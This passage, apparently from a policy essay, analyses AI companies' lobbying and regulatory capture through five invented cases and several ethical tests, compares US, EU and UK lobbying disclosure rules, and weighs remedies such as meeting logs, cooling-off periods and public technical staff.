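Thompson thinks the hypocrisy requirement puts too much weight on officials' character, since much institutional corruption happens openly and among people who mean well. Warren's standard is also hard to apply to AI because the decisions affect almost everyone. Companies can use it to argue for a large say because a rule might cost them billions of dollars, although people who might be killed by a dangerous model have more at stake and probably have no lobbyist.

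Under the publicity test, a request is objectionable if the company could not make it openly. Immanuel Kant proposed a version in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that a plan is unjust if it would fail once people knew of it. According to Thompson, Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti apply a similar idea to officials. In their view, officials act corruptly when they pursue an agenda they could not publicly justify under the mandate of their office. A company passes the test when it privately reports an unrepaired software flaw, because it can explain to anyone why it is withholding the details. It fails when it asks for an exemption written so that only it will qualify and hopes its rivals won't notice.

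A company can easily pass the publicity test if it does not mind criticism, as OpenAI showed when it openly supported limiting developers' liability in Illinois for mass deaths. A company can also pass easily if it has an appealing justification for what it wants. In the news articles that Birhane and colleagues studied, "red tape" and the national interest were among the most common justifications for giving the industry what it wanted.

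Finally, under the equality test, nobody should have more say simply because they are rich. Democratic Audit's *Recent developments in the United States vividly illustrate inequality’s threat to democracy* (2014) describes economic elites as having far more than their share of political influence. Such influence does not require misconduct. According to *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, a century of research has led to a general consensus that free participation in politics favors corporations over scattered or poorly funded groups.

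Garcia Gibson (2024) argues in *Influence match* that corporate lobbying can sometimes make influence more equal by bringing policy closer to what people want. An AI company that lobbied for safety rules that most voters favor might do this. But voters would then be relying on the company's goodwill, and another company with as much money could lobby the other way. Wealth is also hard to separate from knowledge in this industry. An engineer who has trained a frontier model deserves a hearing because they know how it works, but gaining that knowledge is very expensive.

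### Five invented cases

In one hypothetical case, an agency hears that an unreleased model can find flaws in the software that runs water systems, and it asks the developer for a briefing. The agency meets with the company's engineers because they built the model, and it is not deciding anything yet. The only worry is that the agency depends on the developer for information because it cannot run the model itself. If the engineers also recommended which models a future rule should cover, they would be lobbying, and it would matter who else the agency heard from.

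*Confidential bill text.* While a Senate committee is inviting public comments on an AI bill, a company emails a twelve-page draft to four offices and marks it confidential. Two offices copy a clause that exempts models used only inside the company that built them. Nobody receives a gift, but the people who send comments cannot argue against the clause because they do not know it exists. Few of them could pay lawyers to write a similar draft. The request passes the publicity test if the company would defend the exemption in public.

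Suppose an official writes an agency's rules on model testing. Four months after the rules take effect, a company hires the official at five times the salary and announces it in a press release. If they discussed the job before the rules were finished, the company may have offered it in exchange for favorable rules. Even if they didn't, dependence is still a problem, because agency staff may have to ask a company employee what a rule meant.

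Suppose the head of a leading AI company gives $5 million to a committee that supports the president. Three weeks later, the executive is one of 20 guests at a White House dinner and brings up chip exports. The president's staff say they would have invited the executive anyway, which is plausible. Political parties openly sell seats at fundraising dinners, but a president could hardly announce a price for a seat at a White House dinner.

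*A threat to withdraw.* A government plans to require outside tests before new AI models go on sale. An AI company's chief executive tells the minister that the company will switch off its assistant for the country's eight million users unless the tests become voluntary. The company offers nothing in return, and it could make the same threat on television.

| Case | Exchange | Dependence | Exclusion | Publicity | Equality |
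|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested briefing | Passes | Fails if the agency cannot check | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Confidential bill text | Passes | Doubtful | Fails | Depends on the clause | Fails |
| Hiring the policy's author | Depends on timing | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Dinner after a donation | Probably fails | Fails | Depends on what they discuss | Fails | Fails |
| Threat to withdraw | Passes | Fails if services rely on the product | Doubtful | Passes | Doubtful |

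The briefing and the threat have similar results, but most people would object much more to the threat because dependence on the company matters more there. An agency that doubts a briefing can ask more questions or wait, while a minister whose hospitals run on the company's assistant may be unable to refuse its demand. Birhane and colleagues list economic coercion of governments as one way to capture regulation, but they count only explicit threats. Wei and colleagues left private threats out of their discussion because they thought them less relevant to the United States.

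Some threats to leave contain information the minister needs, such as that the company cannot run the tests in time. One way to tell these threats from bluffs is to ask whether leaving would still make sense for the company once the rule had passed. A company that could comply cheaply and would lose millions of customers by leaving is probably bluffing.

Counting passes and failures would therefore be misleading. The dinner does worst on the tests, but it might lead to nothing, while the threat could overturn a safety law. The tests are more useful for identifying what is wrong in each case, because different faults need different remedies. Thompson notes that institutional corruption usually grows out of a real need, so reformers have to find another way to meet that need. Drug research needs money, for example, but the money doesn't have to come directly from drug companies. Similarly,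 agencies need to know what AI models can do, and banning briefings would leave them ignorant.

### The rules in force

US lobbying law is mostly about disclosure. The Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbying contact as any spoken or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, rules, executive orders, government programs and contracts, or appointments that need Senate approval. Several conditions narrow this broad definition.

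A lobbyist is someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying, including preparation, over a three-month period. For someone who works 40 hours a week, the threshold is about 104 hours a quarter, so an executive could lobby for two full weeks every quarter without counting as a lobbyist. The U.S. House of Representatives gives the example of an employee who spends a quarter of her time on a bill and contacts one congressman in June. Her company does not have to register until she contacts him again in August. A company that spends no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter does not have to register either.

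In the executive branch, the covered officials are the president, the vice president, White House staff, the most senior appointees, generals and admirals, and lower-ranking political appointees. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered. If the agency staff in the first invented case were career scientists, the briefing would not be a lobbying contact, even if the engineers had recommended a rule.

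The law also has many exceptions. Testimony to a congressional committee, comments in a public proceeding, and speeches and articles do not count as lobbying contacts. These exceptions make sense under the publicity test, because anyone can read or hear what the company said. The exception for written answers to an official's request for specific information is harder to defend, because the answers can stay private. A company might even argue that this exception covers a draft bill that an office asked for, though that would stretch the meaning of "information." Exempt work still counts as lobbying activity if it supports contacts that are not exempt.

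The European Union's Transparency Register has no time threshold. Since 2021 it has covered the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and it applies to companies' own staff as well as consultants and nonprofits. Lobbyists who do not register cannot meet commissioners or their senior officials, and the main penalty for breaking the rules is removal from the register. But the register does not cover answers to direct requests for facts or expertise. Some companies complain that nonprofits lobby without being held to the same standards. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, calls this view mostly misguided in *Discussing lobby regulations avoiding the treacherous cliffs of superficial political equality*, but it concedes that many nonprofits are too relaxed about disclosing who funds them.

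The UK's register, created by a 2014 law, covers only consultants who contact ministers or permanent secretaries, the top civil servants in each department, on behalf of paying clients. AI companies have their own policy staff, who never have to register, so the register leaves out most of the contact that matters. The LSE blog post *We will get nowhere in the lobbying debate*, written while Parliament was considering the law, said the bill was aimed at professional lobbying organizations and defended the long-standing access of unions, industry associations and expert bodies.

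| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own lobbyists | Covered above the 20% threshold | Covered | Not covered |
| Spending | Reported quarterly | Reported yearly, in ranges | Not reported |
| Officials' meetings | No general requirement to publish | Published for senior Commission officials | Published for ministers, by department |

US lobbying reports would show little about the invented US cases. The Senate draft would appear as lobbying on a numbered bill, without the text or the company's position. The former official's name would appear only if the official became a lobbyist. Election filings would show the $5 million donation, but no lobbying report would have to mention the dinner. In Britain, a threat the chief executive made in person would not appear on the register, though the minister's published list might record a meeting "to discuss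 AI policy".

### Proposed remedies

Meeting logs require the least work of any remedy. Officials would publish whom they met, when and about what, and outsiders could compare the dates with donations and see who never got a meeting. The logs would therefore help people apply the exchange, exclusion and equality tests. An official who spent five minutes recording each of ten outside meetings a week would lose less than an hour. A more serious drawback is that some visitors would stay away, so logs would need exceptions for whistleblowers and delayed publication for security matters. They would also have to include phone calls, or people would call instead of meeting.

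The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not expect much from transparency alone. An employee of an EU think tank thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would be only slightly effective. A think tank executive described dinners that stretched the limits on gifts, and the researchers suggest that disclosing such events could make officials and companies more accountable. Meeting logs also need clear categories. Corporate Europe Observatory's count gives industry 87% of the Commission's 2023 meetings on AI, while one interviewee put the figure at 77%. The figures may differ because they rest on different definitions of an AI meeting or of industry.

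To help meet the publicity and exclusion tests, a rule could require legislators who use a company's clause to publish the company's draft and name its author. Outside readers could then find problems early, as they did once Anthropic's draft bill leaked. But legislators and companies would find it harder to try out ideas privately, and some companies would evade the rule by dictating their clauses over the phone. An interviewee at another think tank also told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a proposal exists may matter most, because it determines how officials see the problem. A rule that applied only once a legislator introduced the bill would miss that stage.

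Cooling-off periods make it harder to use a job as a delayed reward, so they mainly serve the exchange test. They delay the use of contacts but do not end it. Guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the example of a former chief of staff who waits out a one-year ban, then phones her old boss to ask only about the status of a bill. The guidance suggests that this probably counts as lobbying, because her client would expect the call to help influence the member. US law also permanently bars former executive branch officials from representing others on specific cases they handled, such as a particular contract. That ban generally does not cover broad policies, so it would not cover the testing rules that the official in the invented case wrote.

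A longer ban on a narrower subject would fit that case better. The official could join the company immediately but could not work on the testing rules for, say, two years. Broad bans would do more harm because they would discourage experts from working in government. Inexpensive training could also help ethics reviewers, whose reviews Wei and colleagues report are less rigorous in AI than in older fields because the reviewers know little about the industry's jobs.

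Public technical staff are the main remedy for dependence. An agency with its own engineers could check a company's briefing if it also had access to the model and the company's records. Hiring them would cost more than keeping logs. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year, including benefits, 100 engineers would cost $50 million a year, before any spending on computers. That is less than the combined federal lobbying spending of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at their 2026 rate.

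It matters who pays the government's technical staff. An academic told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no public funding or require outside money, and that companies can fill the gap. If the industry paid technical staff, the government would again depend on it, this time through its own staff. A former congressional staffer also thought that technical expertise sometimes makes legislators less likely to adopt the most extreme regulation. That could make policy better or weaker, depending on the rule.

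Reformers have paid less attention to people who lack access to officials. Apollonio, Cain and Drutman (2008), in *Access and Lobbying*, observe that political reform often means election reform. According to *Public affairs practice and lobbying inequality*, lobbying rules mostly aim to prevent corruption and treat unequal influence as a secondary concern, if they consider it at all. The paper supports giving resources to groups that a policy will affect deeply but that have lacked the means to lobby. Such support would help meet the exclusion and equality tests.

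A fund of $10 million a year could give 50 groups $200,000 each, enough to hire about one policy specialist. If officials chose the groups, they could favor their allies, and groups that depended on the money might hesitate to criticize the government. A panel chosen partly by lottery would reduce the favoritism. Groups that received money should also disclose their other funders, as The Good Lobby urges. Wei and colleagues warn that consulting more people can slow policy down, which is a drawback when models change every few months.

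None of these remedies would do much about a company that threatens to withdraw its product. A log would record the threat, and public engineers could judge whether the company was able to comply, but hospitals would still rely on the assistant. The government would need a second supplier and a tested way to transfer its records and software to that supplier. Spare capacity looks wasteful in normal years, so governments would be tempted to cut it.
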